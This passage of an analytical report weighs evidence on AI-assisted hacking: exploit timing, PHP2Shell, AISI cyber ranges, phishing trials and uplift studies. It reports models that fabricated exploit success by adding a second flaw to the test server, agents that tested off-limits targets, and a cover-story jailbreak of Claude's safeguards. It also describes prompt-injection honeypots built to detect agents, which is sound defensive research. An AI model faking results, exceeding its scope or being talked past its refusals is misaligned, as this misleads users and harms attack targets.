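Monthly trends can differ too. Recorded Future's *August 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) counted 73 high-impact flaws that needed urgent fixing, 14% fewer than in July, while Google counted 22 zero-days that month.

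### How fast attackers exploit a flaw

The best-known measure of speed is Mandiant's mean time to exploit, the average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation of the flaw. Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026) reports that the mean was 63 days in 2018 and fell below zero in 2024. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates it at minus seven days, which means that exploitation began on average a week before the patch.

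The mean time from patch to exploitation can be negative even when attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. If they exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, yet owners who patched within a week would have been safe from nine of the ten. Garrity's figures suggest that exploitation typically does come later. Attackers exploited 28.96% of the flaws in VulnCheck's data on or before the day of publication and, as far as anyone knows, the other 71% or so afterwards.

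Attackers can still exploit a flaw within days of its disclosure. In February 2026 they began exploiting one in BeyondTrust software that companies use to control remote access. Greig reports that Google saw one group exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. An autonomous research agent from Hacktron AI had found the flaw, so AI contributed to these attacks even if none of the six groups used AI.

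Neither the zero-day count nor the time to exploit is a clear measure of attackers' AI use, because defenders who search software with AI disclose more flaws, which gives attackers more to choose from. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Better detection with AI may also raise the zero-day count.

Much of the change also has older causes. The mean time to exploit had already fallen below zero in 2024, a year for which *AI Hacking Incidents* lists no attack that AI carried out itself. In 2025 Google attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware and the exploits it needs, than to traditional state espionage groups. Charrier and colleagues think Chinese espionage groups have also become better at sharing exploits among themselves. We would need to know how attackers found each flaw and wrote each exploit to isolate the effect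 of AI.

### Decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy server that looks vulnerable and records whoever attacks it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in, so researchers don't have to rely on victims to notice and report an attack. The difficulty is telling AI agents apart from the many ordinary bots, which run fixed scripts.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, tried to do this for Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. They modified a decoy of SSH, the service administrators use to log in to servers remotely, and planted instructions in the text it sends back. This is a defensive use of prompt injection. An ordinary script ignores the instructions because it doesn't interpret text, while an agent may follow them. A curious human may follow them too, so the researchers also timed the replies. A person usually takes longer than a model to read and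 type.

Palisade Research's decoys recorded 800,000 hacking attempts and six potential AI agents in their first few weeks. A later version of the paper reports 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents, or about one agent per million attempts. By June 2026, the project's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, had passed 16.6 million interactions.

One per million is the share of attempts made by agents, not the share of attackers who used them. A simple bot may try thousands of passwords on one server, while an agent may need only a few attempts, so counting attempts makes agents look rarer than they are. The test also misses agents that resist prompt injection and attackers who scan the internet with an ordinary script and use an agent only after finding a promising target. On the other hand, some of the eight may have been researchers or hobbyists trying out an agent.

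Defenders have since developed other ways to exploit agents' weaknesses. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025) describes 15 techniques, most of which don't rely on prompt injection. They protected all 11 capture-the-flag machines in the paper's tests. But these were test machines, and stopping a known agent is easier than identifying what kind of visitor has arrived. Decoys also don't fool everyone. Human testers fell for them about 37% of the time in a study by the security company Horizon3.ai, described in hrbrmstr's *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (2026).

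### PHP2Shell: thousands of exploits, few that worked

In October 2026 a very large number of people used AI to try to exploit the two flaws that PHP's developers patched on 21 October, which became known as PHP2Shell. Up to 70% of websites run on PHP, according to CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* (2026). Researchers had used AI to find the flaws. Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that OpenAI called them "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory". Press coverage suggested that anyone could take over a PHP website with a few web requests.

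Supposed exploits appeared almost immediately. Google later put their number in the hundreds and found most of them useless. Taylor (2026), a programmer, wrote in a blog post on the day of the patch, *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability*, that there were thousands and that none worked on a standard installation.

Taylor blames the models for misleading their users. Someone who doesn't understand the flaw asks a model for an exploit and gets back code with a convincing record of a successful attack. In several published examples, however, the model had added a second, severe vulnerability to the test server, and the attack depended on it, so the exploit would fail on any normal website.

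Before language models, publishing an exploit usually took enough skill that the author could tell whether it worked, so a surge in published exploits was a reasonable sign of danger. A model can now produce something in minutes that looks like an exploit, and the number published mostly reflects how many people asked a model for one.

In *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com*, security researcher James Pavur (2026) describes testing the flaws on his own public server. He put the key to a wallet with $500 of bitcoin on a cheap server running PHP and invited readers of Hacker News, a popular technology forum, to steal it. The traffic overwhelmed his logs, but in the ten hours or so that he could measure reliably, about 20,000 internet addresses made a serious attempt. Over about 26 hours, PHP crashed roughly 2,075 times in a way that suggests attackers were corrupting its memory. Two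 people started the program that could read the key, but only one got the key out.

There were 2,075 crashes but one theft because an attacker who corrupts a program's memory at random will usually just crash it. To take control, they have to put the right data in the right location, which depends on how the server is set up. The winner built his exploit for Pavur's exact configuration. Pavur concluded that the flaws were exploitable outside a laboratory, but that unskilled people with AI could "not yet" exploit this kind of flaw.

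His test is limited because he doesn't know how many participants used AI or how good their models were, and the constant crashes may have spoiled some promising attempts. A criminal with a reliable exploit would also have more to gain from using it elsewhere than from the $500.

Attacks on real websites also seem to have been limited. By 26 October attackers had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Across the web as a whole, few attacks may have succeeded because so many owners rushed to install the patch, but that can't explain Pavur's result, since he had left his server vulnerable. He kept the challenge open for nine hours after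 the first theft, and nobody else got the key.

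## Controlled tests: what AI agents can attack in simulated networks

Pavur could study only the attackers that turned up, whereas experimenters running a controlled test choose the model, the target and the budget, and can repeat the same attack many times. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release, has tracked AI hacking skills since 2023 using steadily harder targets.

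### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, an agent can read a hidden string only by exploiting a planted flaw, so scoring only requires checking whether the agent returned the string. AISI has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They test skills such as attacking websites, breaking weak cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

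A model's score also depends on how long it can keep trying, which AISI limits with a token budget. AISI gives recent models up to 2.5 million tokens per run on the two easier levels and up to 50 million on the two harder ones, and it averages the results of five runs. A model that fails with 2.5 million tokens may succeed with 50 million, so scores are comparable only if the budgets match.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level tasks in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete tasks at this level before April 2025.

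Small differences between models mean little on a test of this size. Digital Watch later reported expert-task scores of 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 52.4% for the older GPT-5.4. If about a quarter of the 95 tasks are at expert level, each is worth roughly four percentage points. The top two models are then less than one task apart, and a single task would account for most of the difference between Mythos Preview's two scores. Both models lead GPT-5.4 by about four tasks or more, which is harder to attribute to luck.

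Difficulty labels also don't always predict how well a model will do. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking skills of AI models, tested two OpenAI models on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 14% on easy challenges, 15% on medium ones and 17% on hard ones. The newer GPT-6 Astra's rates were 63%, 30% and 39%. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and neither solved any in the top category, "Elite".

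### The Last Ones: a whole intrusion in 32 steps

A capture-the-flag task leaves out most of an intrusion. The player knows that a flaw exists and which program to look at. A real intruder has to decide which of many machines is worth attacking, keep track of which password opens what, and recover when a promising approach fails. A model could therefore excel at capture-the-flag tasks and still fail at these other parts of an intrusion.

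A cyber range tests whether the agent can combine the skills. AISI builds its ranges from simulated computers, services and vulnerabilities. It usually arranges these into a sequence that starts once the attacker has access to the network. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. It has four subnets (separate sections of the network) and about 20 computers, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

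AISI records how many steps a model completes as well as whether it finishes, so it can compare models that never finish. It allows up to 100 million tokens per run. Models were still making progress when they reached this limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised their scores.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

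Mythos Preview's average lead over Opus 4.6 came mostly from the three runs in which it got past the middle of the range and finished. It averaged 22 steps over ten runs, or 220 steps in total, and the three finished runs account for 96 of them. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. This suggests that a few difficult steps stopped both models, rather than a general lack of skill, although seven runs are too few to be sure.

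A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The model itself may have improved much less than this doubling suggests. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the run, a model would need to get 96.3% of its steps right to finish three times in ten, and 98.4% to finish six times in ten. Luck could also account for some of the improvement. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their twenty runs succeeded, the later version would still have six or more of those successes about 18% of the time.

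The later version's results on a second range, Cooling Tower, are better evidence of improvement. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. Neither the first version of Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 could finish it, although Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. The later Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The earlier failure showed little about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network.

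Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-defended company. They lacked defenders and common security tools, and models were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker could already reach.

### What repeated attempts add

A success rate of 3 in 10 may sound reassuring, but an attacker can try again. Suppose each run succeeds with probability 0.3 and the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. The probability that five runs all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The probability that at least one succeeds is

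1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, or 83%.

With ten runs it rises to 97%. The average success rate understates the danger from an attacker who can make several runs and needs only one to succeed.

The 83% is also very uncertain because it is based on only ten runs. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval), so the probability of at least one success in five tries could be anywhere from roughly 30% to more than 99%.

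Some evaluators count a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Irregular also gave 22 short challenges to GPT-6 Astra, which solved 20 of them at least once. A model that solves each challenge 30% of the time would score 30% if every attempt counted, but about 83% if it had five tries at each challenge and needed only one success. The 83% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can retry freely, and the 30% figure to one who gets a single chance.

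Independence is a fairly good assumption for a range that the experimenters reset after each run, but a bad one for many real attacks, partly because networks differ. A model might succeed 60% of the time against half of all companies and never against the other half, because they have no flaw it can find. Its average success rate is still 30%, but five tries against a randomly chosen company now give a 49% chance of success, instead of the 83% expected if tries were independent, because half the companies are safe however often it tries.

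Defenders may also notice a failed attempt. Suppose each failure has a 50% chance of getting the attacker locked out for good. An attacker who plans five tries then has a 46% chance of succeeding, and further tries add almost nothing. A failed attempt can also crash a service that the next attempt needs, as happened about 2,000 times on Pavur's server.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An agent that keeps notes on its failures can avoid repeating them, so its fifth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than its first. The real chance of success could then be above 83%.

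Results vary between runs partly because of the model, which usually chooses its words with some randomness, and partly because of the network. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, tested an agent on a practice network called Game of Active Directory. Active Directory is the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage accounts and permissions on their Windows computers. The agent compromised accounts, but outcomes on this network depend partly on chance and timing. An agent that looks for a password just after a user has logged in may find one it would have missed an hour earlier. A single demonstration on such a network can show that an attack is possible, but it takes many runs to learn whether an attacker could rely on it.

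### Zero Energy: a network with no planted route

After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI needed a target that could still separate strong models from weak ones. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture.

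AISI deliberately built an attack route into The Last Ones but not into Zero Energy, so there was no guarantee that Zero Energy had a solution. Models had to find their own route through it, and AISI could not score them against a list of known steps.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a simulated network with three separate Active Directory forests, which are self-contained groups of accounts and computers with their own administrators. One was for the corporate offices, one for managing the network, and one for research. Administrators had to work from a dedicated machine, the network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, and security software ran on the computers.

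Each model started on a computer with standard security-testing tools and a network connection, but no login for the company's systems. AISI told it to take control of the Windows computers in the research section by recovering the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password, and gave it no further instructions.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models. The two Astra models solved the range in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

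| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an infrastructure fault unrelated to the model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than AISI had allowed for each run on The Last Ones, so higher token use does not explain the success on the harder range.

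Many headlines gave the time of the model's fastest run, including Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). That run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The median run took about three times as long. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months that AISI needed to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test and passing it are different jobs, so this comparison doesn't show how human attackers would have done.

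AISI was most struck by how the Astra models worked. They formed hypotheses about the target systems, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and combined what they learned from different machines. When they had no suitable tool, they built or repaired one. They drew on details of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen models work this way in its earlier ranges, perhaps partly because those ranges had a planted route, which gave models less reason to invent anything.

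GPT-5.6 Sol's failure supports the view that the two kinds of range test different abilities. The model had the best result on The Last Ones in the comparison The Decoder reported, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. Its great skill at finding a planted route was apparently not enough on a network without one. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

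### How far twelve successes out of twelve go

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, a big change from Mythos Preview's three in ten. This shows that it was consistent but doesn't prove that it would never fail, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding all twelve times. An attacker whose runs nearly always work has little need to retry, so the odds of succeeding over repeated attempts hardly matter.

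The greater uncertainty is about other networks. All 23 successes came from one simulated company, so they are strong evidence about that company but much weaker evidence about others.

Irregular also tests models on a set of multi-step scenarios in which they must plan an attack, adapt and recover from failures. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on these was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Zero Energy, Astra scored 100% and Sol scored zero. Both evaluators found a large improvement, but it looked larger on Zero Energy because that test has a single target and a pass-or-fail score.

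AISI had also misconfigured the network's router. It intended the models to start outside the network and break into the company's externally reachable computers first, but the error let them disguise their connections as coming from inside and reach protected internal services directly. They still had no login, but AISI considers this equivalent to an assumed breach, a test in which the attacker already has a foothold. The result therefore applies to moving through a network, not to getting into one from the internet.

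This matters less than it might seem, because many criminals don't break in themselves. Medusa's members, for example, can buy access from brokers. A buyer might even get a working password, which the models lacked. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it.

Other conditions made the attack easier. AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login secrets to make them harder to steal, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. The machines also lacked security updates released from September onwards, so they were more than two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Many real companies are further behind than that, but a careful one would not be.

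The most important omission is a security team or AI system to respond to alarms, though automated security software did run on the computers. Defenders might have disconnected the machine that the model was working from, reset passwords or planted decoys like those in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*. AISI doesn't claim that the models could have avoided detection, kept their access or done real damage in a live network.

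How much a security team would have changed the outcome depends on how quickly it acted. GPT-6.2 Astra typically finished in under a day, while the intruders in Mandiant's investigations went unnoticed for a median of 14 days. A team that took that long to notice the agent would be too late. But human intruders often try to blend in with normal work, and Google found that fully automated attacks leave many more traces, so an agent might set off alarms that a careful person would not. Zero Energy also didn't test whether an agent could stay inside a network for a year, as a spy might want to.

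The test network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that companies accumulate. These differences could have made the test easier or harder. The models had less to search through, but they also had fewer weak spots to find and nobody to trick with a phishing message.

Lack of internet access held the models back, because they could not look anything up or download tools. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human to steer them could also have improved their results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a skilled attacker. For these reasons it calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That description fits what the models can do on this range, but it fits attacks on real companies less well, because the range had no defenders, and real ones might stop a model that succeeded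 every time in the test.

### Safeguards and the "Critical" rating

AISI tested all three models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, such as training to refuse certain requests and filters that block them. Someone with an ordinary account who asked GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a company would be using a version with those safeguards.

With the safeguards on, experimenters would have trouble telling whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it refused. Testing without them is also useful because safeguards can fail. GTG-1002's operators got around Claude's training with a cover story, and an attacker who found a comparable jailbreak for GPT-6.2 Astra might get capabilities close to those AISI measured.

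OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks its results support the rating. OpenAI launched the model in mid-November with tighter safeguards on higher-risk requests. Thesis9 reports that only approved security professionals can use a more permissive version, and that OpenAI monitors their use.

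### How the National Cyber Security Centre read the result

The NCSC responded to AISI's results on the day they were published with Peter Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which addresses organisations deciding how worried to be. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes his main conclusions. The results "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. But the NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British companies' networks, especially those that don't meet the government's basic security standards.

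The second judgement goes beyond what AISI tested, since Zero Energy was a hardened network and the NCSC is talking mostly about weaker ones, but it seems reasonable. A model that can find its own route through a network with no planted flaws will probably also find the default passwords and unpatched servers that many companies have. The frameworks in the Swiss and British cases already did so with models that were less capable, or at least not shown to be as capable. The main doubt is whether an agent would cope with the size and disorder of a real company, which no test has yet measured.

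The NCSC also expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection only helps a company that has someone to respond. It advises organisations to take offline anything that doesn't need to be on the internet, and to patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)". It considers any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. A median cost of $168 is a good reason for a company to reassess any risks it accepted because an attack would take a skilled person several days.

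### How far behind are open-weight models?

OpenAI's safeguards protect the public only while attackers have to use OpenAI's services. AISI therefore also measures how long open-weight models take to match the hacking ability of the best closed ones. In July 2026 it estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The estimate combines different tests, and the gap varies between them. On 70 narrow tasks, the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models from four to five months earlier, according to The Decoder. They were further behind on cyber ranges. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers may find it easier to match a rival's performance on short puzzles than its ability to sustain long attacks, which are more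 dangerous.

AISI warned in July that its estimate didn't show whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A later result suggests they can repeat at least some of that progress. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with Anthropic's June model. The two performed about equally on three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones, but neither finished AISI's hardest range. Moonshot AI released the weights in November, five months after Claude Mythos 5 came out, so the gap stayed within the July estimate.

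Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. GTG-1002 would not have needed its cover story with a model whose safeguards had been removed. Attackers with an open-weight model normally have a capable model without safeguards, which is the same condition that makes AISI's tests look artificial.

Defenders can use this gap to estimate roughly how much warning they have. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so a gap of 4 to 7 months would mean an open-weight model of similar ability arrives between mid-March and mid-June 2027. The NCSC also expects comparable models to become openly available during 2027. Open-weight models have lagged further on ranges than on short tasks, so the later end of that period may be more likely for an attack like the one on Zero Energy.

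## Trials with people: AI against professionals, and AI as the author of lures

AISI's cyber ranges showed whether a model could take over a network, but not how a professional would have done on the same network in the same time. Researchers have also run trials with people, in which they had professionals and agents work on the same network, sent AI-written phishing emails to real inboxes, and compared volunteers with and without access to a model.

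### ARTEMIS and ten professionals on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in the computer science networks of a large research university. The test covered about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000, a student-level account and a machine with standard testing tools, and worked for up to ten hours.

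The team also built its own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models that work in parallel. A separate module checks each finding before submission. One version used only GPT-5, and the other used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Participants earned 1 to 8 points for each flaw's severity, plus points for how hard it was to find and exploit. Those who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it got a small deduction instead of the exploitation points.

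| Place (of 15) | Participant | Reports submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

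The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Its rank doesn't depend much on how the team weighted the score, since it came second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone. But the score doesn't penalize false reports, which waste a network owner's time. Two of this version's 11 reports were false, as were five of the GPT-5 version's, while eight of the professionals submitted no false reports.

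The study's best-known cost figure, $18 an hour, is for the version that placed seventh. The version that placed second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 an average American penetration tester earns. Neither figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched every agent session or the IT employee who monitored the network.

Agents and people missed different flaws, often because they used the computer differently. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through TinyPilot, a browser-based remote-control tool. ARTEMIS handled graphical interfaces badly, so it reported some minor misconfigurations in TinyPilot and moved on. It also reported failed logins as successful, because the server returned a success code while sending it back to the login page, which a person would have seen.

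The same habit helped ARTEMIS on one old server. The server's encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not load the page, and the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS connected from the command line and exploited the server. ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once, while one of the top professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. This suggests that it struggled more with recognising where to look than with exploiting what it found. The software around the model also made a large difference. GPT-5 came seventh when run in ARTEMIS and last when run in CyAgent, and Claude Code refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same Claude model without a refusal.

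The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so the study provides little evidence about avoiding detection. Ten people took part and each version of ARTEMIS had one scored run, so another attempt could easily have changed the order in the middle of the ranking.

### Phishing trials

The best-known phishing experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors the message to the recipient. They randomly assigned 101 people, mostly students and others connected to universities, to four groups:

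| Emails | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The study concluded that AI performed on par with human experts, but each group had only about 25 people, so a click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 72%. The comparison was also uneven because the AI searched the web for each target and wrote an individual email, while the experts wrote a single email for their whole group.

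A much larger trial found that people were still better at writing lures. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) targeted all 7,741 employees of a German university, TU Braunschweig. The software started with an email address, searched the web for its owner, summarised what it found and wrote a message. About 10.0% of the recipients clicked. A senior researcher, given the same information and seven minutes per target, got 24.2% of 99 recipients to click. For generic emails, the click rate was 3.7% when a model wrote them and 4.1% when a person did.

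The team's conclusion that AI personalization "almost triples" the click rate probably overstates the effect, because the groups differed. The personalized emails went only to people with information about them online, while most of the generic ones went to people with none, some of whom may have had dormant accounts. The researchers also sent generic emails to a few hundred people who had information online, and about 5% to 7% of them clicked. Compared with this group, the click rate for personalized emails was about 1.5 to 2 times as high.

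The result may also understate what attackers can do now. The team ran small open-weight models on its own hardware because it assumed an attacker would not want an AI company to notice them. In an informal trial with a few volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets.

Even the small models were cost-effective, at about $0.03 per email or roughly $0.30 per click, while the human expert spent about half an hour of work per click. A criminal who wants one particular executive's password would still do better to write the email himself, but one who wants any password at a large institution can send thousands of emails at about $30 per thousand.

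More information about the target did not make the AI's emails more effective. The one-third of recipients with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the others. Czybik and colleagues found that the model tended to paraphrase a long profile and drift from its specific details. Recipients with long profiles may also be more careful, although their response to generic emails was not clearly different from that of the others.

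Another experiment suggests why details can backfire. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to rate phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The emails drew on four levels of information, from the name of the workplace to a coworker and a shared project. With each added level, the odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28%, but the convincingness rating rose by only 2.4 points out of 100. Participants became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when the request would normally have come through another channel.

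Both studies put some care into their lures. *2026: The Year of AI Slop* (2026), by the email security company Proofpoint, reports that criminals often don't, and describes real AI-assisted campaigns as "much sloppier" than the warnings about them. The trials measure what a competent attacker could achieve, so their click rates may not apply to the average phishing email.

Click rates also vary too much between populations to compare across studies. In a test that Heiding designed for Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, about 11% of 108 older American volunteers clicked on links in emails written by chatbots. The recipients and emails were different from those behind the 54% click rate of 2024, so the lower rate doesn't show that AI had become worse at phishing.

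### From a click to a loss

A click is only an early step towards a loss. The victim usually has to enter a password or open a file, and the attacker has to get past any second login check and make valuable use of the access before being stopped. In the German trial, the link led to a page of security advice, so recipients had no chance to enter a password. Some may have clicked out of curiosity and gone no further.

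A large rise in the click rate can also add little danger. If an attacker emails 50 employees and needs only one to click, his chance of success is 87% at a click rate of 4% and 99.5% at 10%, assuming the employees decide independently. The danger then depends more on what the first victim gives away and how quickly a colleague reports the email. Drawing on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks, Townsend (2026) similarly argues in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* that companies should measure leaked credentials and reports as well as clicks.

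In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance scams, in which the scammer builds trust over weeks of messages before asking for money. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, but one was a language model. Of the participants, 46% complied with a request from the model and 18% with one from the human operator. The difference is only about six people, and complying with a request in a study is very different from sending someone your savings. But writing these messages is most of the work in such scams. The team interviewed 145 insiders and found that 87% of the staff in one operation handled the early conversations.

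In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners could not reliably tell AI-generated scam calls from human recordings, and some mistook a human for an AI because the speech was "too flawless". This makes an artificial voice a poor warning sign. The finding doesn't show that the listeners would have believed the caller's story, since they could have doubted it whoever was speaking.

### Uplift: the same task with and without a model

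Uplift is how much access to a model improves what a person can do. Few public trials have measured it for hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, May 2026) reports the results of one of the largest, which AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three complete attack chains. Half of them, chosen at random, could use chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

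Access to AI made no statistically significant difference to most outcomes. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical experience. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The chatbots helped novices most with the first questions in a chain, perhaps by teaching them the basics or encouraging them to continue. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, which slowed them down.

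The 18-point difference was not significant, but the models may still have helped. If half of the participants were novices, there were about 40 in each arm, and the difference would have a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The true uplift could then be anything from nothing to nearly 40 points.

A trial from November 2026 found much larger effects with better tools and more experienced people. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people and matched them in pairs, mainly by penetration-testing experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other had no AI. Each person had eight hours to test the same simulated network. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

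| | People with AI | People without AI | AI alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings (mean) | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Severity score (mean) | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Found flaws in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested targets that were off limits | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI found more flaws and scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Working alone, the agent scored higher than the average person it assisted, but it spent its time on one externally reachable website and never got into the internal network. Human persistence sometimes helped. When one participant's agent concluded that it had run out of options, he told it to keep looking, and it found a way in. Another participant accepted the same conclusion and stopped. However, the agent's single failed run alone is weak evidence that it needed a human, because many of the assisted participants also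 failed to get in.

AI also made the participants' attacks more alike. Twelve of the 13 participants who got into the internal network with AI used the same entry point, so a defender who blocked that entry point might have stopped most of the assisted attackers. Two unaided participants got in through a network gateway that no assisted participant managed to exploit, and an unaided participant had the highest score.

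Attacking targets that are off limits can be a serious legal problem for professional testers, but it is no drawback for criminals, who have no permitted scope. Lin and colleagues did not see the agent in their study leave its scope, but somebody was watching it at all times.

It is still unclear whether AI helps novices or experts more. RAND's larger estimates for novices would suggest that AI narrows the skill gap. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a study of reverse engineering, also found that AI brought novices up to the experts' level of understanding, although false alarms made AI bad for finding vulnerabilities. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports the opposite from a hacking competition with 1,078 teams. However, the 120 teams with AI agents had chosen to use them, so they may have differed from the others in other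 ways.

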